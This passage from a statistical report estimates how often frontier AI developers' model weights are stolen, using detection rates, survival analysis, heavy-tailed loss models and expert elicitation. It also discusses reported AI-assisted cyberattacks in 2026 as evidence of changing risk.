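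These tests measure whether the developer finds a theft, not whether the public hears of it. If a developer finds 60% of thefts and discloses half of those, q is 30% for outside analysts. The testers may also be easier to catch than real spies. *Cyber Assessments* (2019), from the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), describes a widening gap between the capabilities of the office's test teams and those of hostile states. Test results are therefore best treated as an upper limit on q for elite services.

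Investigators could look for real intrusions by picking developers' systems at random for a thorough forensic search, whether or not anyone suspected a problem. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) proposes a similar approach for disease, in which a random sample of people is tested after voluntary testing has ended. Because the sample is random, it does not depend on who volunteered. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) extends the method to imperfect tests, but the correction depends on how often the test misses a case, which investigators would not know for elite intruders.

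Later discoveries can also help if they come from the attacker's side. Suppose a defector brings a list of ten thefts by one intelligence service, and analysts already knew of two. The estimate of q for that service is then 20%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 56%. Unlike a second incident database, the defector's list doesn't depend on how well the victims detect intruders. But it covers only one service, and perhaps only the operations the defector knew about.

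### Should q have a prior?

Without direct measurements, an analyst can still put a prior on q, perhaps based on expert judgement. The best argument for doing so is that leaving q out amounts to certainty that every theft becomes known. Officials also have to set budgets whether or not the data identify the theft rate. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, argue that keeping an unidentified model is sometimes better than adding assumptions just to identify it.

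The approach works well when the prior is based on real measurements. For tuberculosis in Brazil, Stoner and colleagues could use separate studies that estimated the detection rate at 91%, 84% and 87% in three successive years. Nobody has comparable estimates of how often the theft of model weights is detected.

With weaker information, a prior can produce conclusions that look like findings. Suppose two analysts both think q is equally likely to be 80% or 10%. After seeing the developers' clean record, the analyst with a Gamma(1, 50) prior on thefts gives the lower value a probability of 56%, while the analyst with a Gamma(2, 10) prior gives it 82%. Nothing in the record distinguishes poor detection from a low theft rate. The second analyst becomes more convinced that detection is poor only because they expected more thefts.

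More data would not correct a bad prior on q. Even if a very long record showed that the known rate was 0.05 per firm-year, a q between 10% and 100% would allow a true rate anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5. The data would rule out rates below 0.05, a kind of indirect learning that *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) describes. Within the remaining range, the estimate of the true rate would still depend on the prior.

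*Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) puts a prior only on what the data can identify and reports every answer consistent with it. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) also allows a prior on what the data cannot identify, as a way to add the researcher's beliefs when there are good grounds for them.

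Reporting the set first shows whether a decision requires a prior on q. The $20 million measure that would stop half of all $1 billion thefts is worth buying if the theft rate exceeds 0.04 per firm-year. Suppose everyone agrees that q lies between 10% and 90%. With the uniform prior, the average known rate is 0.05, so the average theft rate is between 0.056 and 0.5, and the measure is worth buying whichever value of q in the agreed range is correct. With the Jeffreys prior, the average theft rate is between 0.028 and 0.25, and the measure is worth buying only if q is below about 63%.

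## How long do firms go before a first known compromise, and is the risk changing?

Dividing thefts by firm-years counts a theft in a developer's first month the same as one in its fourth year. That works if the rate is constant. But the risk may grow as a developer's models become more valuable or as attackers get better tools, in which case the estimate also needs to account for when thefts happen.

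Survival analysis is the statistical study of how long it takes for an event to happen. Medical researchers use it to study patients, as in *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm* (2026), and economists use it to study companies, as in *Green production as a factor of survival for innovative startups* (2020).

### Survival and hazard

Let T be the time from a firm's entry into the study until its first known compromise. The survival function, S(t), is the chance that T is longer than t. The hazard, h(t), is the rate of compromise at time t among firms that have had none so far. The two are linked by

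S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

If the hazard is a constant λ, this becomes exp(−λt), the Poisson formula from earlier sections. A piecewise-constant hazard is constant within each period but can differ between periods. The estimate for each period is the number of first compromises divided by the firm-years observed in that period.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes nothing about the hazard's shape. Each time a firm has its first compromise, the analyst multiplies the survival estimate by the share of firms under observation that escaped:

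S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all event times up to t

Here n is the number of firms under observation just before the event and d is the number compromised at that moment. A firm with no known compromise counts in n until its observation ends.

The table shows eight invented firms, with time measured from each firm's first frontier model.

| Firm | Years observed | Why observation ended |
|---|---|---|
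| A | 1.0 | Merged with another company |
| B | 1.5 | First known compromise |
| C | 2.0 | Fell behind the frontier |
| D | 2.0 | Study ended |
| E | 2.5 | First known compromise |
| F | 3.0 | Study ended |
| G | 4.0 | Study ended |
| H | 4.0 | Study ended |

When B is compromised, seven firms are under observation and six escape, so the estimate falls to 6/7, or 86%. Four firms are still under observation when E is compromised, and three escape. The estimate falls to 6/7 × 3/4, or 64%, and stays there until year four. A firm therefore has an estimated 36% chance of a known compromise within four years.

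A standard 95% confidence interval for that 36% runs from 10% to 85%, and it should be wider if one campaign caused both compromises.

For the five developers in the running example, the Kaplan–Meier curve is a flat line at 100%, because none of them has had a known compromise. The 95% lower bound on four-year survival is 0.05^(1/5), or 55%, which is the rule of three in another form. The method gives no estimate beyond year four.

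### What the dates add

The eight firms had two compromises in 20 firm-years, a rate of 0.10 per firm-year. The dates of the compromises add information beyond these totals only if the hazard changes with age, size or something else the analyst can measure.

Splitting the record at year two gives one compromise in the first 14.5 firm-years and one in the remaining 5.5, so the estimated hazard rises from 0.07 to 0.18 per firm-year. This is weak evidence of a real increase, because even with a constant hazard there would be a 47% chance that at least one of the two compromises fell in the later period.

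The effect of a firm's age is also hard to separate from the effect of the calendar year. If all the developers released their first frontier models in the same year, a hazard that rises with age looks the same as one that rises for every firm as attackers improve. Comparing firms that started in different years can separate the two, but only if the data include far more than two compromises.

Analysing only the time to first compromise also discards repeat events. In the wide cohort of real companies, six clear cases met the broadest definition of compromise. This analysis would keep four and drop two of OpenAI's three. Ikegami and Kikuchi (2020) avoid this loss by comparing the times between successive breaches at Japanese firms.

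### When the clock starts and stops

Suppose a developer is founded in 2016, releases its first frontier model in 2020 and becomes worth a foreign intelligence service's effort in 2023. If intruders get in during 2025, the time to first compromise is nine, five or two years, depending on the starting point. Starting when the firm becomes a worthwhile target suits the theft of weights best, but outsiders can't observe that date. The capability threshold suggested earlier is a safer substitute than the first known attack, which would leave firms that nobody attacks out of the study.

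Some firms enter the study late. Suppose the analyst's incident records begin two years after G's and H's first frontier models. Those two years can't count as free of compromise, because the records would have missed any that occurred. G and H therefore join the calculation at year two, which leaves only five firms under observation when B is compromised and lowers the four-year survival estimate from 64% to 60%.

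Start dates are often missing. Mukherjee and Moore, in *Cryptocurrency Exchange Closure Revisited (Again)*, studied how long 822 exchanges stayed in business. For the 270 without a reliable start date, they used December 2016, just after their main source began tracking exchanges. They dropped another 82 exchanges whose recorded start date came after the last day of trading.

The date of an intrusion may be uncertain too. *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks* (2022) examined 2,123 breach notices filed in California from 2012 to 2020. About 11% gave no date for the breach, and 37% lacked that date, the date of discovery, or both. If investigators know only that a firm's first compromise began between times a and b, it contributes S(a) − S(b) to the likelihood, which is the chance of a first compromise in that interval.

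Choosing a single date instead can change the estimates. If E's intrusion began at 1.2 years rather than 2.5, the estimated chance of compromise within four years falls from 36% to 29%, because more firms were under observation at 1.2 years. But the constant-rate estimate rises from 0.100 to 0.107 per firm-year, because E contributes less time before compromise.

The calculation above treats A's merger as unrelated to its risk, but a compromise can drive a company out of business. Moore, Christin and Szurdi's *Revisiting the Risks of Bitcoin Currency Exchange Closure* (2016) covers 80 exchanges, of which 25 had suffered a breach and 38 had closed. The odds of closing were 13 times higher in a quarter with a breach. If an AI developer sold itself after an undisclosed theft, the analyst would record that it left without a compromise, which is the dependent censoring described in the previous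 section.

Merged companies should count as one firm after the merger, so that their later years are counted only once. Moore and colleagues faced the reverse problem with an exchange that closed and reopened, and counted it as two.

Including only victims in the cohort distorts a survival curve, just as it overstated the theft rate in the earlier sector comparison. Here the cohort would contain only B and E. Estimated survival would fall to 50% at 1.5 years and to zero at 2.5 years, wrongly implying that every firm is compromised by then.

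### Studies of real organisations

Published studies of time to compromise mostly cover leaks of personal data. Buckman, Bockstedt and colleagues (2017), in *Do Organizations Learn from a Data Breach?*, studied the time between breaches at 2,221 US organisations from 2010 to 2016. Of these, 172 had a total of 267 repeat breaches. The data include only organisations that had already had a breach, so the results describe the wait for another one and can't give a rate for firms in general.

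After a hack, the hazard of another known breach was 73% lower than after a breach of unspecified type. Buckman and colleagues suggest this is because organisations can find and fix the flaws that hackers use. But breaches of unspecified type made up only 2.5% of the records, which is a small group to compare against. The hazard was 48% higher where organisations had to notify the state's attorney general. Buckman and colleagues attribute this to the notices, which make breaches easier for a public database to find.

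A constant hazard also fitted their data poorly. Letting the hazard change with time since the last breach raised the log-likelihood from −857 to between −808 and −760, depending on the model, and the hazard rose with that time. It may have risen because known breaches were becoming more common everywhere, in which case the effect of age is again being confused with that of calendar year.

*The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) also strongly rejected a constant hazard, using breaches at listed US companies from 2005 to 2015. Its treatment of companies without a breach is less convincing. It assumed that their time to the next breach was normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of 3,651 days (ten years), which implies a 16% chance that this time is negative.

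In *Survival of the safest*, Whitman, Kriletic and colleagues selected 500 large US companies by size before looking for breaches, and found 31 incidents from 2004 to 2019. If all 500 were observed throughout, that is about 0.004 known incidents per firm-year. The preliminary results show more incidents at financial and healthcare companies than at energy and communications companies, more at companies with higher profits, and rising risk over the period.

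Survival models can also test whether security measures work. In *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, Johnson describes a study with Kwon that followed 2,386 US hospitals for five years. They used a Cox model, which multiplies a baseline hazard of any shape by a factor for each firm's characteristics, and found lower failure rates with investments made before a breach than with those made in response to one. A similar study of AI developers isn't possible because there are no thefts to compare.

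None of these studies measures how long a company withstands spies who want its most valuable secrets. They are useful here mainly as a warning against assuming a constant hazard without checking it.

### Are attacks becoming more common?

Several sources report a sharp rise in attacks in the autumn of 2026. On 24 November, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Attackers were combining software built for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an AI agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

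As late as 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared.

Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that companies notified Japan's privacy regulator of fewer than 200 cases of unauthorised access a month from April to June, then 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September. The daily rate of reported cases therefore rose about fivefold, from about 10 in September to 52 in the first 16 days of October.

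The number of attacks may have risen by less than the number of reports, because one attack on a cloud provider can produce reports from many victims. If, for illustration, 500 of the 830 reports came from five such attacks, there would be 335 separate attacks in 16 days, or about 21 a day. That would be about twice September's rate, assuming that each September report was a separate attack. Some of October's cases may also be older intrusions that companies found once they started looking, since companies must report within days of discovering a breach, however long ago it began.

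Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, describes a Reuters survey of 16 security companies that reported 30% to 100% increases in breaches. These increases are large, but much smaller than Japan's.

Known compromises of AI developers are also concentrated in 2026. Under the broadest definition, and including the arguable cases, the wide cohort had three compromises in 14.75 firm-years from 2023 to 2025 and five in 4.6 firm-years in 2026, so the rate rose from 0.20 to 1.09 per firm-year. If the true rate had been constant, the chance of five or more of the eight falling in 2026 would be about 2%.

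This evidence is weaker than it looks. Leaving out the arguable cases raises the chance of a split this uneven to 15%, and counting the two TanStack cases as one campaign as well raises it to 34%. Choosing 2026 as the dividing line after seeing the dates weakens the evidence further. All five of the 2026 cases began by July, before the rise the NCSC described, and none involved stolen weights.

Japan's figures don't justify multiplying the rate of weight theft by five, because the NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, which a frontier developer should be better than most at fixing. But petty criminals are not the only ones using these tools. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports an FBI warning that state-sponsored groups also use Artex, the most prominent of them.

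### Does old exposure still count?

If the risk has changed, a clean year from the past is weaker or stronger evidence about the present than a clean year now. A simple way to allow for this is a change point, a date on which the rate jumps from one level to another. Suppose the five developers' current rate is λ, and that it applied throughout the fourth year but was c times lower in the first three. The chance of a clean record is then

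exp(−λ × (15/c + 5))

Each of the 15 early firm-years has a weight of 1/c, so giving them half weight assumes that the risk has doubled. The 20 firm-years then count as 12.5 (7.5 + 5), and the rule-of-three bound rises from 0.15 to 0.24.

| Current rate compared with first three years | Weight on early firm-years | Effective firm-years | 95% bound on current rate | Annual probability at the bound |
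|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 | 35 | 0.09 | 8% |
| Same | 1 | 20 | 0.15 | 14% |
| Double | 0.5 | 12.5 | 0.24 | 21% |
| Five times | 0.2 | 8 | 0.37 | 31% |
| Unrelated | 0 | 5 | 0.60 | 45% |

The two analysts with informative priors are affected less. If their priors describe the current rate, half weight raises the average from 0.014 to 0.016 under Gamma(1, 50) and from 0.067 to 0.089 under Gamma(2, 10).

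The table's first row covers the possibility that defences have improved faster than attacks. If a developer has halved its risk, each early clean year counts as two current ones, because the developer got through it with weaker protection. Analysts who automatically discount old data tend to overlook this.

There is some evidence of improvement. Software makers have been fixing flaws at record rates, and the NCSC said that established security practices would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also said that the new tools are easy to detect because they are noisy, although future versions may be stealthier. Noisy attacks could raise the number of known compromises faster than the true number. But David Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

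If the risk changed recently, very little of the observed exposure reflects the current rate. For example, if the developers' four years ended in early December 2026 and the risk changed in early September, only 1.25 firm-years would fall after the change. The upper bound on the current rate would be 0.28 thefts per firm-year if the risk had doubled, and 0.60 if it had risen fivefold. If the years before the change were irrelevant, the bound would be 2.4 thefts per firm-year, or a 91% annual probability. The 1.25 firm-years would count as only about 0.13 if thefts take 393 days on average to surface.

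If the risk instead doubled every year, the four years would have weights of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, for a total of 9.4 effective firm-years. The bound on the latest year's rate would be 0.32, and if the doubling continued, the bound for the coming year would be 0.64, or a 47% annual probability. With no thefts in any year, we can't tell from the developers' own record whether the risk doubled, halved or stayed the same, so the discount has to come from outside evidence or judgement.

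## How should rare, very large losses be treated?

The estimates so far count every compromise equally, whatever the intruder took, and the cost examples assume that every theft of weights costs $1 billion. Real losses vary enormously. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) examined 4,667 incidents with a known dollar loss. The median loss was $108,000, but the mean was $16.8 million, a larger sum than nine out of ten victims lost. The largest 0.5% of losses added up to about as much as all the others combined.

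### Heavy tails and the tail index

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than exponentially. With exponential losses, if one in ten exceeds $10 million, only one in 100 exceeds $20 million and one in 1,000 exceeds $30 million. The simplest heavy-tailed model, the Pareto distribution, behaves very differently:

P(loss > x) = (x/u)^(−α), for x above u

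Here u is a threshold and α is the tail index. A smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 1, one in ten of the losses above u exceeds 10u, and one in 100 exceeds 100u.

The mean of a Pareto distribution is αu/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. The variance is infinite if α is 2 or less. Real losses are finite, but when the model's mean is infinite, the average observed loss tends to keep growing as more data come in. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) gives typical α values of 2 to 4 for financial risks, 1.2 to 2 for windstorms and floods, and 0.9 to 1.1 for earthquakes.

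The generalised Pareto distribution is more flexible. It describes y, the amount by which a loss exceeds the threshold:

P(loss − u > y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

In the generalized Pareto distribution, β sets the scale and, for heavy tails, ξ is 1/α. Under fairly general conditions, losses above a high enough threshold approximately follow this distribution, whatever the smaller losses look like. Analysts can therefore model the tail without modeling the smaller losses, but they have to decide where the tail begins. Some papers call ξ the tail index, so an index of 0.8 in those papers means an α of 1.25 and a finite mean, whereas an α of 0.8 would mean an infinite mean.

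The usual way to estimate α is the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithms of the losses relative to the threshold:

1/α = average of ln(loss/u), over all losses above u

Suppose five losses exceed a threshold of $1 million: $1.5 million, $2 million, $4 million, $10 million and $60 million. The natural logarithms of their ratios to the threshold average 1.78, so the estimate of α is 1/1.78, or 0.56. The mean is finite only if α exceeds 1, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 1.15, so five losses are too few to determine whether the mean is finite.

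### How one event can double the average

Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with a threshold of $1 million and an α of 1.1. The true mean is $11 million. If an analyst collects 100 losses that fall at evenly spaced percentiles of this distribution, the largest is about $124 million and the average is about $5 million. The average is too low because 62% of the true mean comes from losses above $124 million, and the sample contains none.

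One more loss of about $510 million would double the average. Only about one loss in 950 is that large, but the chance of at least one among the next 100 is 10%. An analyst who saw the average double might conclude that attacks had become more damaging, even though the underlying distribution of losses had not changed.

If α is below 1, the average loss per incident does not converge as more incidents are observed. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) estimates α at 0.7 for the number of people whose personal data each incident exposes. The total number exposed then grows in proportion to time raised to the power 1/0.7, even if incidents occur at a steady rate. Observing for twice as long multiplies the total by about 2.7, so the average per incident rises by about a third.

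### What the studies found

Maillart and Sornette found the same tail for different types and sizes of organisation, although the largest possible loss grew with an organisation's size. In *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019) studied 1,713 US breaches that each exposed more than 10,000 records between 2005 and 2017. They estimated α for hacks over a moving window of 50 breaches. It fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015, so the tail became heavier.

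That finding is disputed. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest had earlier found no upward trend in the size or frequency of breaches from 2005 to 2015. Wheatley and colleagues found the change only in hacks, and an analysis that mixes hacks with lost laptops and accidental disclosures could miss it.

*Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) compared three databases using the Hill estimator and a regression of each loss's rank on its size. It concluded that the mean and variance were infinite in most cases. Dacorogna and colleagues concluded that the mean was finite, using complaints to the French Gendarmerie, which polices rural areas and the outskirts of cities. Of 208,037 complaints from 2015 to 2019, 60,985 recorded a financial loss, and the tail above about €10,000 had an α of 1.24.

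| Study | Data | Measured in | Tail index α (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | Losses of personal data | People affected | 0.7 (0.6–0.8) |
| Wheatley and colleagues | US hacks after 2015 | Records | 0.3–0.4 |
| Eling and colleagues | Malicious US breaches, public database | Records | 0.43 (0.38–0.48) |
| Eling and colleagues | Malicious incidents, commercial database | Dollars | 0.90 (0.63–1.17) |
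| Eling and colleagues | Malicious incidents with losses above $100,000 | Dollars | 0.97 (0.64–1.29) |
| Dacorogna and colleagues | French complaints | Euros | 1.24 (1.21–1.26) |

The studies' estimates differ less than their conclusions do. For records, every estimate of α is well below 1. For money, both intervals from Eling and colleagues include values above 1, so a finite mean is possible. The French interval is narrow because it measures only how much the estimate changes when the same algorithm runs on slightly different subsets of the complaints. When Dacorogna and colleagues used maximum likelihood on the same losses, α was about 1.02, with a range of 0.97 to 1.08, which doesn't exclude an infinite mean.

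### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap between the tail estimates for records and for money could come from the unit of measurement. If the cost of a breach is proportional to the number of records raised to a power b, the tail index α for cost is the α for records divided by b. Wheatley and colleagues cite two estimates of b, 0.76 and 0.3. With an α of 0.43 for records, these would give an α for cost of 0.57 and 1.43 respectively. With the lower estimate of b, the same breaches could therefore have an infinite mean in records and a finite one in dollars. This conversion may be too simple, because Shevchenko and colleagues found no clear relationship between the records affected and the money lost.

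The threshold matters just as much. A lognormal distribution always has a finite mean, but part of its tail can look like a Pareto tail. Take a lognormal with the median of $108,000 and mean of $16.8 million given above. With plenty of data, the Hill estimator would give these results:

| Threshold | Estimated α |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.53 |
| $10 million | 0.70 |
| $100 million | 0.88 |
| $1 billion | 1.08 |

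With any of the first three thresholds, the analyst would wrongly report an infinite mean. More data on the largest values would reveal the mistake, but those data are the scarcest. For US hacks since 2014, Wheatley and colleagues could not distinguish a lognormal tail from a Pareto tail with an upper limit.

Two analyses of one commercial database show how much the choice of threshold can change the estimate of α. Eling and colleagues got 0.90 from the 87 largest malicious losses. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2023) applied six methods to losses at finance and insurance firms, including every loss down to the smallest, $10, and got values between 0.11 and 0.28. Those values mostly describe ordinary losses, so they are a poor guide to the extremes. In the French data, different rules for choosing the threshold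 gave values of α from 1.15 to 1.61.

Selective reporting also distorts the tail. If a loss ten times as large is twice as likely to enter the database, the estimated tail index α is too low by log₁₀(2), or 0.30, so a true α of 1.2 is estimated as 0.9. If companies instead hide their worst losses, the estimate is too high. Eling and colleagues tested for selection by comparing incidents in the six months before and after US states began requiring companies to disclose breaches. They found no clear change in the size of the losses or of the victims. But the test covers only personal data, and fewer than 5% of the malicious incidents in the commercial database have a known dollar loss.

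Figures for the largest losses are also the least reliable. Peters and colleagues point out that reported losses of $1 billion or more are often rounded and that victims or insurers may never pay them in full. Leaving out the few largest losses guards against such errors, but when Peters and colleagues did this, their estimates varied with how many they left out. The French complaints are limited because most came from individuals, who have less to lose than companies. The largest loss in them was about €8 million, compared with $5 billion in the commercial database.

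### Joining frequency and severity

To get the rate of large losses, an analyst multiplies the rate of all losses above the threshold by the share that are large:

rate of losses above x = λ × (x/u)^(−α)

Suppose a group of firms has 0.5 losses a year above the threshold. The table gives the yearly rate of larger ones.

| Size of loss | α = 0.7 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 times the threshold | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.016 |
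| More than 100 times | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| More than 1,000 times | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 0.00002 |

A loss of more than 100 times the threshold happens about once in 50 years if α is 0.7, once in 200 years if it is 1, and once in 2,000 years if it is 1.5. The published estimates of α cover most of that range. Clustering would not change these average rates.

In mid-2018 Wheatley and colleagues used this approach to forecast how many records hackers would take in the US in the last six months of the year. Their model had a growing number of hacks, an α of 0.35 and a cap of ten billion records per hack. The median forecast was 0.5 billion records, the mean was 1.6 billion, and there was about a 5% chance of more than 7 billion. They later reported a total of about 4.5 billion and called it close to the median, although it was nine times the median.

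When α is below 1, the assumed cap largely determines the mean. Raising the cap from ten billion records to 100 billion would increase the expected total from 1.6 billion to about 7 billion. We can't determine the right cap from data on past breaches, because it depends on how many records the largest databases hold.

### A precedent from terrorism

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a statistical outlier. Their data contained 13,274 deadly terrorist events from 1968 to 2007. They removed the New York attacks, which killed 2,749 people, and the largest remaining event had about 500 deaths. They therefore had to estimate the probability of an event more than five times as deadly as any left in the data.

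They drew a random sample of the same size from the remaining events, allowing repeats, and fitted a tail to the events with at least ten deaths. They then calculated the chance that at least one event would kill 2,749 people or more. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results to account for uncertainty about the fitted tail. Under the power-law model, a Pareto tail with an α of about 1.4, each event had about a 1 in 37,000 chance of being that large. Over 13,000 events, that gives 0.36 expected events of that size, or a 30% chance of at least one.

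| Tail model | Chance of at least one, 1968–2007 | 90% interval | Forecast for 2012–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 20–41% | 46% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% | 31% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 6–17% | 19% |

All three models fitted the data acceptably. Re-estimating the threshold in each sample raised the power-law figure to 35% and widened its interval to 18–67%. Clauset and Woodard reported each model's estimate separately because an average could hide how much the estimates differed. Reporting theft estimates the same way seems sensible.

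The forecasts in the last column assume 2,000 deadly events a year. With 400 a year, the range across the models is 4–12%, and with 10,000 it is 64–94%. The assumed number of events therefore affects the forecast more than the choice of tail does. The method also treats all events as independent draws from one unchanging distribution. *Editorial* (Paddock, 2013) notes that other statisticians questioned this assumption. Fitting a separate tail for each type of weapon raised the estimate to 56%.

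### Does this work for AI developers?

Terrorism researchers had thousands of events, all measured in deaths, but the wide cohort of AI developers has six clear compromises and no common measure of their size. The theft of OpenAI's customer data from Mixpanel could involve many records and still reveal nothing about a model. The outsiders who used Anthropic's Mythos may have taken no records. A dollar figure for stolen weights would depend on who had them, what they did with them and how soon a better model appeared.

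Extrapolating anyway would require an arbitrary choice of how much larger a theft of weights is than a minor compromise. The six compromises give a rate of 0.31 per firm-year. If a theft of weights counts as 100 times the size of a minor compromise, the rate of such thefts is 0.012 per firm-year with an α of 0.7 and 0.0003 with an α of 1.5. If it counts as ten times the size, the rate with an α of 0.7 becomes 0.06, and no data support either multiple.

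The method also assumes that the process that produces small events occasionally produces large ones. This is doubtful for AI developers, because a criminal who steals a customer list and an intelligence service that wants a frontier model have different aims and skills. A smooth curve of event sizes also fits model theft poorly, because such theft is close to all-or-nothing. Someone who copies only half the weights generally can't run the model.

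### A ladder of outcomes

A ladder replaces the curve with a few ordered outcomes, such as access to any system, access to research secrets or code, access to the systems that store weights, and a complete copy of a frontier model. Each rung has a probability that an intruder who has reached the one below will climb to it. Suppose there are 0.3 compromises per firm-year, of which 30% reach research secrets or code. If 20% of those go on to reach the stored weights, and 25% of those end in a complete copy, then

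0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.0045 thefts of weights per firm-year

Nuclear engineers already work in a similar way. Wheatley and colleagues describe an international scale that ranks nuclear events by severity, and precursor analysis, which estimates how likely a near miss was to become an accident. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, the Fukushima Daini plant kept one external power line and avoided the blackout that struck its neighbour, Fukushima Daiichi. If we counted only accidents, Daini would look like a success, although it came close to disaster. An intrusion in which someone reached a model's weights but failed to copy them would be just as informative, but a count of thefts would leave it out.

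The developers' own record contains too few compromises to estimate the conditional probabilities. None of the six clear compromises led to stolen frontier weights, but the 95% upper bound on the chance that a compromise goes that far is still 39%. Tests with dummy weights could provide better estimates for the more severe stages. However, errors in the conditional probabilities multiply, so if all three are too low by a factor of two, the final rate is too low by a factor of eight.

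A subtler mistake is to use the average chance across all intruders at every rung. Suppose 90% of intruders have a 10% chance of climbing each of three rungs, and the other 10% have a 60% chance. The average chance at the first rung is 15%, and using it three times gives a 0.3% chance of climbing all three. The correct figure is 2.3%, almost seven times as high. Skilled intruders make up a larger share of those who reach each successive rung, so the average chance of climbing rises to 30% at the second rung and 50% at the third. If skilled intruders are also missing from the count of known compromises, the estimate will be too low even with the right probabilities.

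Heavy tails still matter for the harm that follows a theft. A thief might study a stolen model and never use it, or might use it to attack thousands of companies. If the harm follows a Pareto distribution with a median of $1 billion and an α of 1.1, its mean is $5.9 billion. The $20 million measure that stops half of all thefts would then be worth buying if there were at least 0.007 thefts per firm-year, instead of the 0.04 needed when every theft costs $1 billion.

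If α were 0.7, the mean would be infinite and the same calculation would justify any expense. Capping the harm at $100 billion gives a mean of about $4 billion, and raising the cap to $1 trillion increases the mean to more than $8 billion. The chance that a theft causes more than $10 billion of harm changes much less, from 8% to 10%.

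## What can structured expert judgement add?

The detection probability q, the chances on the ladder of outcomes and the informative priors all had to come from judgement. Structured expert elicitation is a set of procedures for collecting such judgements as probability distributions and recording how the experts reached them. Engineers, volcanologists and health economists use it when data are scarce.

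### From an opinion to a distribution

The organisers first define the quantity, so that every expert answers the same question. They might ask experts to imagine 100 firm-years at companies with the security of today's leading developers, and to estimate in how many of them an outsider would copy a frontier model's weights, whether or not anyone found out. This wording specifies whose weights, over what period, and that undiscovered thefts count, all of which "How likely is a theft of weights?" leaves open.

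The experts then practise on trial questions, because few security specialists are used to thinking in percentiles. Each expert privately gives a median and a range, such as the 5th to 95th percentile. The analyst fits a curve to these values and tells the expert what else the curve implies, and the expert revises any answer that now looks wrong. Finally, the organisers combine the experts' distributions.

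Asking experts only for their best guesses would be quicker but less reliable. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that errors in such point forecasts appear to have a very heavy tail. As with heavy-tailed losses, the average may never converge, however many experts take part.

Four common protocols differ mainly in how much the experts interact and how the final distribution is produced. The table follows the descriptions in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024).

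| Protocol | Contact between experts | Final distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi, as adapted by the European Food Safety Authority | They see each other's anonymous answers and reasons, then revise | Average after a fixed number of rounds |
| Cooke's classical model | None required | Weighted average, with weights earned on test questions |
| IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) | They discuss their first answers, then revise them privately | Average of the second answers, sometimes weighted |
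| Sheffield framework | They discuss their private answers as a group | One distribution that the group agrees a rational, impartial observer would hold |

In Cooke's model, the organisers know the answers to the test questions but the experts don't. An expert's weight is an accuracy score multiplied by a score for how narrow the expert's distributions are. The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Experts with very low accuracy scores get no weight.

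A few bad answers can remove almost all of an expert's influence. On ten test questions, a calibrated expert's 5th-to-95th percentile ranges should miss about one true answer. An expert whose ranges contain all ten answers, with five on each side of the median, gets an accuracy score of 0.55. If the misses are split evenly between high and low, four misses lower the score to 0.10 and six lower it to 0.002.

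### Do the protocols work?

Cooke's model, which weights experts by their performance on questions with known answers, has the longest test record, much of it compiled by its inventor. Early comparisons favoured it over equal weighting in 44 of 45 cases. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that these comparisons tested the weights on the same questions used to set them. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) used separate questions to set and test the weights, and performance weights still beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies.

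That win is less decisive than it sounds because the score multiplies accuracy by narrowness. On accuracy alone, equal weights did better, averaging 0.54 against 0.43. For a theft rate, where the upper tail could determine a security budget, a narrower but slightly less accurate distribution is not obviously an improvement.

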